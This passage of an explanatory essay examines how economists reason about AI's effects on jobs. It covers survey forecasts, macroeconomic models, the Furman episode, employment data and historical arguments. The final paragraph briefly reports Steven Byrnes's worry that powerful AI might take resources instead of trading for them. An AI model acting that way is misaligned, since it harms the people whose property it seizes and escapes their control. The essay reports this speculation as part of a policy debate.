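3. The Fed's models combine the two to project the bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters.
4. The Fed compares the bank's lowest projected capital with the minimum it must hold.

In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, and commercial property prices by 39%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2026). The 32 banks in the test would together lose more than $708 billion. Their main capital ratio, which is shareholders' funds as a share of risk-weighted assets, would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, and all 32 would stay above the minimum.

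A bank's chief executive may think unemployment will never reach 10%, but the bank still takes the Fed's stress test, and nobody asks how likely it thinks the scenario is. Because the Fed runs the test every year, people also have little reason to treat the scenario as a secret forecast. British ministers had no such protection in 2016, when any plan for leaving the EU would have looked like a comment on the referendum campaign.

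Passing one scenario doesn't show that a bank would survive a different one. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) notes that the fall in capital was the smallest in six years, but attributes this to the scenario's higher interest rates, not to better loans. The choice of rates can also hide a weakness. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Fed wasn't yet testing that bank, but the Fed's main scenario for 2022 had assumed very low rates, so a bank that passed would have learned little about this danger.

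A narrow scenario can still be useful, because capital absorbs losses whatever causes them. The Bank of England's 2015 test, which Carney said involved losses twice as large as those of the financial crisis, wasn't designed to prepare banks for the referendum, but the capital they had built up was still available when the vote came. This works only for shocks that hurt banks in similar ways, so regulators should test several quite different scenarios. Critics who think a scenario is badly chosen can say so while the regulator is designing the next one, but a bank shouldn't be able to use that complaint to avoid being tested.

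### Judging a policy afterwards

The Foreign Affairs Committee said that the missing plans had made the new government's job much harder. Heywood said that more planning would have made little difference. They were disagreeing about a counterfactual, namely how prepared Britain would have been if ministers had told departments to plan. Every judgement about whether a past policy worked has this form:

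effect of the policy = what happened − what would have happened without it

Suppose a government pays firms in one region to keep their clerks, and a year later the region has fewer clerks than before. An opponent says that the subsidy failed. A similar region had no subsidy:

| | Clerks before | Clerks a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the subsidy | 10,000 | 9,400 | −600 |
| Similar region without it | 10,000 | 9,000 | −1,000 |

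Without the subsidy, if the first region had gone the same way as the second, it would have ended the year with 9,000 clerks. In that case, the subsidy saved 400 jobs, even though employment fell. If the subsidy cost £8 million, each job saved cost £20,000. But if firms in the first region would have kept 9,400 clerks anyway, the subsidy saved no jobs.

Anyone who blames the subsidy for the 600 lost jobs is assuming that, without it, the region would still have 10,000 clerks. An opponent who refuses to discuss a world without the subsidy, because the subsidy did happen, is therefore already relying on a counterfactual, and one that is less plausible given what happened next door.

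Nobody can observe the first region without its subsidy, so the estimate of 400 jobs depends on how alike the two regions are. Researchers can check whether employment in the two regions rose and fell together in earlier years, but choosing at random which of many regions get the subsidy would be better. The estimate would also be too high if subsidised firms took business from firms in the neighbouring region, because the subsidy would then have caused some of the 1,000 job losses there.

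Preparations are especially hard to judge this way because there may be little to see when they succeed. Heywood credited the Bank of England's planning with making the market reaction much smaller. He may be right, but we can't observe how the market would have reacted to the vote to leave without those plans. The opposite mistake is to call a preparation wasteful because nobody needed it. A council that builds a ferry landing because of a 10% chance that the bridge will close has a 90% chance of never using it. If the bridge stays open, the town is £1 million worse off than if the council had done nothing, but building the landing was still the right decision.

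## What economists expect for jobs if AI advances quickly

A government deciding whether to prepare for very capable AI needs the same kinds of estimates as the council with the bridge: how likely such AI is, what it would do to jobs, and how much a given policy would help. People arguing about AI and work often don't separate these questions. Someone who says that AI will soon put millions of people out of work, so everyone should get a basic income, has made a forecast about technology, a claim about labour markets and a policy proposal. A person who answers "no, it won't" could be rejecting either the forecast or the claim about labour markets, and may not know which.

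Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked separately about technology, its effects and policy. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours. Participants estimated how likely each of three AI scenarios was. They also forecast the US economy under each scenario and made an overall forecast based on everything they believed.

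### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
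- **Rapid:** No freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots do housework faster and more reliably than most people.

In the scenarios, a capability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable. Karger and colleagues also told participants that the scenarios describe capability, not adoption. Regulation, social norms or slow reorganisation could stop firms from using AI for everything it can do. The premise "AI can do most office work by 2030" likewise leaves open how much office work firms will give to AI.

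On average, economists put the chance of the slow scenario at 38.6%, the moderate one at 47.4% and the rapid one at 14.0%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for annual economic growth in the late 2040s and for labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050.

| | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth | Growth if progress is rapid | Participation | Participation if progress is rapid |
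|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economic growth had recently averaged 2.4%, and labour force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. So the economists expected the economy to change only a little, even though they expected AI to improve a great deal. They expected participation to fall, partly because the population is ageing. The reason they gave most often for expecting so little change was that useful inventions spread slowly. One wrote that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and falling immigration.

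The unconditional forecast also gives the rapid scenario little weight. For the five years to 2030, the economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives:

(0.386 × 2.0%) + (0.474 × 2.6%) + (0.140 × 3.3%) ≈ 2.5%

That matches their median unconditional forecast. Medians don't have to combine this way, and Karger and colleagues had invited people to revise inconsistent answers, but the probabilities have little effect on the forecast here. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% and shrinking the other two probabilities in proportion raises it only to 2.6%.

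### What the rapid scenario does to work

Economists expected labor force participation to fall by 7 percentage points under the rapid scenario, from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050, and by 2.8 points under the slow scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference, or 60% of the fall in the rapid scenario, to AI. That is roughly 11 million of the about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. Because the calculation is imprecise, they describe the result as about half of the fall and 10 million lost jobs.

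This estimate has the same form as the one for the subsidised clerks, with the slow scenario used as a substitute for a world without AI's effects. It may be too low, because AI could displace some workers even if progress is slow. Karger and colleagues also warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways, so the gap between the scenarios doesn't isolate AI's own effect.

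Economists expected unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050 under the rapid scenario, but the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. With labour force participation at 55%, about 52% of adults would have a job in 2050, compared with 55% under the economists' unconditional forecasts. Most of that difference comes from people leaving the labour force.

Economists were also much less certain in this scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives their 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 as 45.5% to 61%. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. A government that planned only for the median of 55% would be unprepared for that outcome.

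Growth of 3.5% may seem low for a world in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer, and some of the economists probably didn't fully suppose such a world. In their written explanations, people who departed from the scenarios usually imagined faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics, which is a mild form of premise substitution. Karger and colleagues also suspect that people stayed too close to the historical figures shown on the screen. But an economist who believes that firms take decades to adopt new technology can accept the whole premise and still expect modest effects. Even under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030.

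### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

In a 2025 passage that Karger and colleagues quote, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics but disagree about how fast AI will improve. If he is right, two people who disagree about jobs should agree once they assume AI will improve at the same rate.

Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling the economists' forecasts and measuring their variance, a standard measure of spread. They then divided the variance into four parts:

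| Source of the spread | Growth to 2030 | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

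Most of the spread comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, since they gave wide ranges. But Cunningham's claim is about disagreement between economists, so the second and last rows are the relevant ones. For growth to 2030, disagreement about the economy explains about 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about AI.

In the table at the start of the survey results, economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability of moderate or rapid progress. But supposing rapid progress, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3% and the economists 3.5%. This resembles the case of the two forecasters who both predicted a 22% chance of high unemployment for opposite reasons, except that here the researchers found the disagreement because they asked for conditional forecasts.

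Despite the 0.3% figure, economists disagree about how likely the slow scenario is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. These differences have little effect on the forecasts because most economists expected fairly similar results from each scenario. The probability of rapid progress would matter much more to the forecast of someone who thinks it would bring growth of 20% a year. Cunningham may therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people at AI companies who expect explosive economic growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not capture the most extreme views.

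The figures for 2050 are also harder to interpret than those for 2030. The scenarios specify what AI can do at the end of 2030, but not over the following twenty years. One economist wrote that by 2050 AI would probably reach the level of the rapid scenario in every scenario, only at different times. An economist who expects AI to stall after 2030 would give a very different forecast for 2050, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about the economy rather than about AI. That could explain part of the jump from 11.6% to 39.7%. The 2030 figures are a better test, and they still support Karger and colleagues.

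The sample is another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and few of them took part. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had identified as well known, which included Nobel laureates. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

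### What AI has done since the survey

Participants answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and AI has improved a lot since then. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is about what they can do at the end of 2030 in the slow scenario. AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which goes well past the slow scenario, where it rarely solves hard problems in new ways.

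The moderate scenario's standard for software is much higher: AI can do almost all jobs that take up to five days. The scenarios also cover novels, housework and driving, so success in mathematics and programming doesn't show which scenario will best describe 2030. But that success does make the 38.6% chance the economists gave slow progress look too high.

Their conditional forecasts should go out of date more slowly, because news that AI is improving quickly doesn't by itself show what very capable AI would do to employment. Karger and colleagues report some early evidence of this. A separate expert panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than the original survey's participants had, but made similar economic forecasts.

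### How automation could lead to unemployment

Karger and colleagues let each economist decide how quickly firms would adopt AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, make adoption part of the premise and use a model of the US economy to work out the rest. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, employs Korinek and published the study.

The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI can affect their tasks directly. Everyone else, such as electricians and construction workers, is in the other group. Unemployment arises in four steps:

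1. AI takes over some cognitive tasks and helps people with others. Output rises, but firms need fewer cognitive workers.
2. Pay for cognitive work would have to fall for firms to keep everyone on. It adjusts slowly, closing only half of the gap in a year, so firms lay people off.
3. Cheaper cognitive work raises demand for the work that goes with it. If architects' drawings cost less, for instance, more people may want builders. Wages and job openings increase in the other occupations.
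4. The people who lost cognitive jobs look for work in those occupations, but a software engineer can't become an electrician overnight. Unemployment rises by the number of people who have lost cognitive jobs minus the number whom other employers have taken on.

Korinek and colleagues ran the model for three scenarios. In the extreme one, AI can do 50% of all the tasks in the economy and firms use it for 60% of those, so AI is involved in 30% of tasks. It does nine-tenths of these without a worker. The results are for the start of 2030, and the wage figures are comparisons with an economy without AI:

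| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

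In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers as a whole earn almost exactly the same because their share of income has fallen by a quarter. Nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Among workers, electricians gain roughly as much as office staff lose.

The 15.4% is growth in the final year alone. Over the five years to 2030, growth in the extreme scenario averages about 8% a year, still more than twice the 3.3% that economists expected under Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The economists assumed that AI could do the work but mostly doubted that firms would use it quickly, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume that firms do use it, without estimating how likely that is. Two people discussing "very capable AI" will probably misunderstand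 each other if they don't specify whether firms are using it.

The effect on unemployment also depends on how wages behave. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, they would be 2.8% higher than without AI, and 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. An economist who says that AI won't cause mass unemployment may therefore be picturing a world where office workers keep their jobs but earn about two-fifths less than they would have without AI.

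Another uncertain assumption is how easily the economy can add computers and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is normally 9.7% higher than without AI, but it is 9.2% lower if capital is hard to expand, because more of the gains then go to people who already own capital.

The model leaves out both robots, which could take over physical work too, and the chance that laid-off workers spend less and so cause further layoffs. It also assumes that workers who change occupations immediately earn the going wage in the new one. Because of these simplifications, the scenarios probably understate the harm to people who lose their jobs.

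The three scenarios barely differ before 2028, so the small effects seen in employment data so far fit any of them. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast capabilities and adoption are growing. Anthropic's economists add that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### What the public's assumptions imply

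Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked people about the assumptions that go into the model rather than asking them to predict unemployment. They asked when AI will be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, and whether it will work alone. They also asked how long someone who loses a job to AI will take to find one in a new occupation.

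Respondents' opinions varied widely. More than half (52%) expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then, but 40% thought it would never make one. About 30% expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time those tasks take.

The typical respondent thought AI would be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, which is close to the extreme scenario. But they expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do, and to work alongside it about half the time. They also thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search.

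The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with 4.2% fewer cognitive jobs than in mid-2026 and overall unemployment of 4.6%. The two are close partly because the researchers took every assumption they hadn't asked about from the substantial scenario. The unemployment figure was also calculated by one model from people's answers to other questions, and they might have given a different figure if asked directly.

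Still, asking for specific guesses is a useful way to question someone who distrusts a big hypothetical. A person who would dismiss "suppose AI causes mass unemployment" may be willing to guess how long an office worker would take to retrain. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is an online version of the model in which readers can enter their own guesses and see the resulting economy.

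### Wages when AI can do all work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from a much stronger premise, that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, labels this "Premise 1" and does not try to show that it will come true. His second premise is that computing power keeps growing without limit. The model has no dates, and its conclusions are about the long run.

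Restrepo's model can accommodate the common objection that a machine could never replace a therapist because patients want a human being. He replies that enough computing power might make up for the missing human touch, for instance by providing a superb therapist who is available at any hour. If that takes an enormous amount of computing power, replacing therapists is possible but too expensive, and people keep the job. A reader who disagrees with Restrepo can still estimate how expensive it would be.

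Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, which might include crafts or live performance. To keep growing, the economy needs more and more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work soars, but it doesn't need more supplementary work. He shows that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

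People still earn wages in this economy, because computing power is scarce and a worker saves some of it. But nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job:

highest possible wage = computing power needed to do the job × value of each unit of computing power

Suppose a computer would need 1,000 units of computing power to do an hour of a plumber's work, and each unit could produce 3 cents' worth of something else. The plumber can then earn at most $30 an hour. If more computers make the economy a hundred times larger, the limit is still $30. Wages stop rising as the economy grows, so workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero.

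Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and earn more. Competition for workers would therefore keep their total pay at least that high. The argument covers workers as a group, so some could still lose badly while others gain.

Restrepo's model also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in the AI-free zone would need land, energy and buildings, and AI firms might outbid them for all three. This is why the model by Korinek and colleagues can produce lower average wages when capital is hard to expand, while Restrepo's can't. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks it is limited, since AI would also help to produce more energy and make more land usable.

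How smoothly workers adjust depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, AI takes over tasks gradually as computers become cheaper, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If firms have enough computers but lack the software, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work at once. When AI can do the last task that a group of workers did better than anyone else, their wages drop suddenly to what a computer would cost. They may have been earning unusually high wages just before that, because everything else was already automated.

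### Economists inside an extreme scenario

In October 2024, about 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters met in Boston for a two-day conference called Threshold 2030. The organisers asked them to set aside their own expectations and write about the economy in three scenarios. In the most extreme, AI outperforms people at all cognitive work by 2030 and can immediately take over nearly any human job.

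The participants did as they were asked. For the extreme scenario, they described unemployment as high as 40%, governments paying a universal basic income, and AI displacing people from almost all cognitive work. They also discussed who would gain, which countries would fall behind, and how people would find a purpose without a job. Many expected poor infrastructure and slow institutions to delay firms' adoption of AI even in this scenario.

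The organisers also asked participants what they actually expected, and these forecasts were far less dramatic. Participants expected 9% fewer programmers, 6% more doctors, and little change in workers' share of income by 2030, so imagining 40% unemployment had evidently not persuaded them to expect it.

The 40% came from a writing exercise, not a model or a poll, so it can't serve as an estimate. But the participants were able to reason from a premise most of them seem to have thought unlikely, and then return to their own views.

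## How premises are refused in public argument about AI and jobs

The organisers of Threshold 2030 could ask their guests to put their expectations aside for two days, but nobody can ask that of newspaper readers or people on social media. People replying to the same remark about AI and jobs may therefore be answering different questions.

### Furman's 20 economists

In October 2026 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, launched a website of economic data and analysis that he had built in his spare time, mostly with Claude. Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. He said that if he were running the council today and had to choose between 20 staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems" (Irwin 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). He added that the council would still need people to attend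 meetings and talk to the press and Congress, but said this had been only a fraction of its work.

Three days later, Irwin (2026) collected other economists' replies in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. None objected that Furman isn't running the council, so they had no trouble with the hypothetical itself. But his remark combined a claim about what AI can do, a claim about how many people the council would then need, and a decision to do without them, and the economists replied to whichever part bothered them.

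Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, doubted that AI could do the work. He thought that explaining to a White House how that morning's jobs report fits its agenda and the president's trip to Iowa takes someone who can read the room, and that AI "sucks at that and probably always will". Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, agreed that AI makes research better and faster but thought it would create more work for economists. He had built AI tools at two federal offices, and said both then needed more economists because demand for their work grew.

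Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who once worked for Furman, asked where senior economists would come from if nobody hired junior ones. Anna Wong of Bloomberg extended the idea to a scenario she called science fiction, in which the ageing experts have no successors, AI supplies the ideas, and social policy has failed to prevent a disaster. Neale Mahoney of Stanford wrote that people should build organisations where humans and AI complement each other.

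Of these five, only Bernstein disputed what AI can do. The others accepted at least some of Furman's premise and argued about what would follow or how to respond.

Sahm expanded her reply in a column for Bloomberg, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). She argued that the council exists to stop bad ideas, and that AI models often fail to point them out. Her example was the economist Kenneth Arrow, who used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, when he was on the council's staff in the 1960s. Someone could test her claim about AI models by giving one a set of old proposals, some of them terrible, and counting how many it objects to. Furman had also said it would be wasteful for junior staff to spend their days minding machines. Sahm replied that this depends on how employers choose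 to design jobs, which no test could settle.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) wrote on 1 November that he was mad at himself for choosing a provocative example that "backfired and closed off the conversation". He restated the claim more carefully, saying that the council had about 35 staff when he ran it and that he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of their work. He thinks AI could do 95% of his own work as a junior staffer there in the 1990s. The other 5% included finding Joseph Stiglitz a new tie after a spill. He wrote that whether a future council *should* replace people was a different and more important question.

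Furman also said he wasn't ranking people by talent. The chair spends most of the day in meetings, briefings and hearings, while many brilliant economists mostly write analysis and email it to someone. He expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, to be safer than some senior economists at his old one, because the junior staff run meetings and build coalitions.

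"Closed off" seems too gloomy, since Mulligan and Sahm both gave Furman something to think about. But naming a particular office in a premise encourages the people who loved working there to defend it. He might have got further by asking, "Suppose AI could do everything your staff did at a keyboard. How many people would you still need, and how would you train the next chair?" Even with that wording, he would also have had to show some people what the newer systems can do, because he found they were still picturing the AI of a year or two earlier, which made up facts and repackaged Wikipedia.

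### "The data show no such thing"

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the debate about AI and jobs to when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strong the forces that create new jobs are. Someone who asks "what if AI could do most work?" is supposing that AI is already reliable and asking about job creation. People often reply by citing employment statistics or history, or by saying that the question rests on a fallacy. Any of these can be a proper answer, depending on how strong the premise is.

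The strongest argument from current data is that employers have had generative AI since late 2022 and it has improved enormously, yet it has had little visible effect on the labour market as a whole. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made this argument in July 2026, pointing out that American unemployment was 4.2% in June and that there was about one job opening for each unemployed worker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). Unemployment hadn't risen faster among people whose work Claude often automates than among others. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a Yale Budget Lab analysis in October also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

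The main exception is young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also found no economy-wide job losses in records from the payroll company ADP. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

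Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at knowledge people can write down and teach from a textbook, which is mostly what new graduates have to offer.

The researchers don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was in wide use. The pattern is worrying enough to watch closely, but it isn't yet a sound basis for a forecast.

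All these figures come from an economy in which AI can't do most work. McCrory says that no occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes his description of AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged". So the data give good reason to doubt that the premise is already true, but they are a weaker guide to what would happen if it became true.

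Employment figures could even mislead, because they could look healthy until shortly before employment collapsed. Suppose a clerk needs ten hours to write a report, and AI takes over nine of them. Each clerk can now write ten times as many reports, and if customers want ten times as many at the lower price, no clerk loses a job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this effect in May 2026. But once AI can do the tenth hour of work as well, no one needs to hire a clerk, however many reports customers order.

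Current data would be better evidence about the conditional if AI could already do some whole occupation more cheaply than people and firms still hired people for it. That would suggest that customers prefer humans or that firms reorganise slowly, and either might still be true in 2030.

The data are also the right reply to an unconditional forecast with a date. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg argues that if this were happening at the pace Amodei described, exposed occupations should already show higher unemployment. But Amodei's five years run until 2030, and McCrory's own forecast covers one year: "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now". McCrory also answers the hypothetical, accepting that if AI began to automate innovation itself, standard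 economic models allow for something far more dramatic.

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) considers a future in which AI is a "general substitute for human labor", although Anthropic's economist sees no significant effect so far. These positions can be consistent, and the Bank of England did something similar in 2016, when its economic forecast assumed a vote to remain in the EU and its contingency plans assumed a vote to leave.

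### "New technology has always created new jobs"

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, confidently makes the historical argument in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. About a third of American workers were in farming in the early twentieth century, compared with about 2% in 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and the workers moved to factories, shops, hospitals and offices. Spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs and came with about 1.5 million new jobs for financial analysts. Travel agencies employ half as many people as in 2000, but the remaining workers' pay has risen from 87% to 99% of the average weekly wage.

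The argument gets stronger when we add the people who predicted otherwise. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* lists several, and they were wrong about different things:

- In 1589 Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars. The machine existed, so her worry was about what would follow from it. Knitting machines spread in the end, and mass unemployment did not follow.
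- In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They couldn't, so we never found out what such machines would do to employment. Anyone who brings up Simon is giving a reason to doubt the premise.
- In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. Hospitals now use AI widely in medical imaging, and radiologists are in short supply.

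Hinton's mistake is the most useful of the three. Radiologists read scans, but they also check the patient's history, decide what is urgent, explain the results and sign the report. The case is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a job disappears once AI can do the best-known part of it. But we can't infer from it what hospitals would do with AI that could handle the whole job.

One reader of the Andreessen Horowitz essay replied that tractors needed people to drive them. History turned out as it did because farm workers who lost their jobs could move into work that tractors couldn't do. If AI can do most work, it can probably do most of the new jobs too, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. Another reader objected that the transitions in the essay took 20 to 50 years. In that time, an occupation can shrink as older workers retire and their children choose other work. A much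 faster change would hit people in the middle of their careers.

History is strong evidence about the effects of AI that takes over many tasks but leaves people plenty to do. The evidence gets weaker as the premise moves towards AI that can do nearly everything people do, because no past technology could do that. Anyone who wants to know whether such AI would cause mass unemployment has to work it out from prices, wages and demand.

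### "That's the lump of labour fallacy"

In autumn 2025 a magazine asked a group of experts about the claim that if AI raises productivity as much as its supporters suggest, shareholders will enjoy a bonanza while blue- and white-collar workers suffer heavy job losses. Rob Atkinson, who runs a technology policy think tank in Washington, began his reply with "Won't happen." The rest of Atkinson (2025), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, contains almost every kind of answer people give to this question.

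He first says there is no reason to think AGI will arrive soon, if ever, which denies the premise. Then he considers "much better AI" and argues that massive amounts of work would remain, because school buses would need an adult on board and robots wouldn't be arresting criminals. This is partly premise substitution, since he replaces AI that sends productivity soaring with AI that can't do most jobs. But the bus example is partly a real answer, because parents might want an adult on board even if a machine could watch the children perfectly well, and that preference could protect some jobs however good AI became.

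Atkinson's next argument does address the conditional. He says people who expect AI to destroy jobs commit the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistake of assuming that the amount of work to do is fixed. If AI halves the cost of legal advice, clients spend the savings on more legal advice, or on restaurants and personal trainers. If law firms keep some of the savings as profit, their owners spend or invest it. Either way, the money creates demand that somebody has to meet. Atkinson adds that competition would stop firms from keeping all the gains, and that even if Americans earned an average of $600,000 a year, they would still want more.

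The amount of work isn't fixed, and many gloomy predictions have failed because people forgot this. But people can expect demand to grow without limit and still expect mass unemployment, if they also expect very capable AI to meet that demand. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century while demand for horses collapsed. Unlike horses, people can learn other trades, but that helps only while there are other trades in which they are worth hiring. The Andreessen Horowitz essay is wrong to claim that the job apocalypse requires human wants to freeze just as intelligence gets cheap, because people could go on wanting new things and buy them from machines.

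The fallacy is also about the number of jobs, not their pay. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, people still work, but the cost of computers limits their wages. "There will always be work" could therefore be true even if that work didn't pay enough to cover rent.

Atkinson ends by warning that if AI leaders keep frightening people, the country will slow AI down. Nothing in the essay shows that he denies the danger because he dislikes the remedy, which would be solution aversion. He may have found the AI of 2025 unimpressive and also disliked regulation. Andreessen Horowitz makes money from AI and would like the public to be calm about it, but Anthropic makes money from AI too, and sceptics often dismiss Amodei's warnings as advertising. When someone denies a premise, you can tell which question they have left unanswered, but not why. To find out why, you would have to change one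 condition and see whether the answer changes, as Campbell and Kay did when they paired the same climate forecast with different remedies.

### Does economics training get in the way?

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, argued in 2025 that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. He uses AGI to mean a combination of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company, running it for years and learning new skills as needed. He stresses that this doesn't exist yet, but complains that many economists can't take it seriously even as a supposition, because it doesn't fit their concepts.

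The words "labour" and "capital" are his first example. Economists learn to class anything that isn't a human worker as capital, along with injection-moulding machines. But an AI that starts companies and looks for new opportunities behaves more like a person than a factory machine.

Byrnes's most interesting argument is about prices. When a country's population grows, wages don't have to fall in the long run, because more people find more things to do. This is the reasoning behind the lump of labour reply, which Atkinson uses to reassure people. Byrnes accepts it, but adds that firms usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. AGI would be both a worker and a product. Each extra AGI would still find something worth doing, while the cost of making the next one kept falling, so firms would go on making more. He concludes that the market would have no stable price,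 and that growth would feed on itself and become explosive.

He also thinks economists rely too much on GDP, which can miss a transformation if the new technology is cheap. He thinks they are so used to studying trade that they forget to ask whether powerful AI might take things instead of trading for them.

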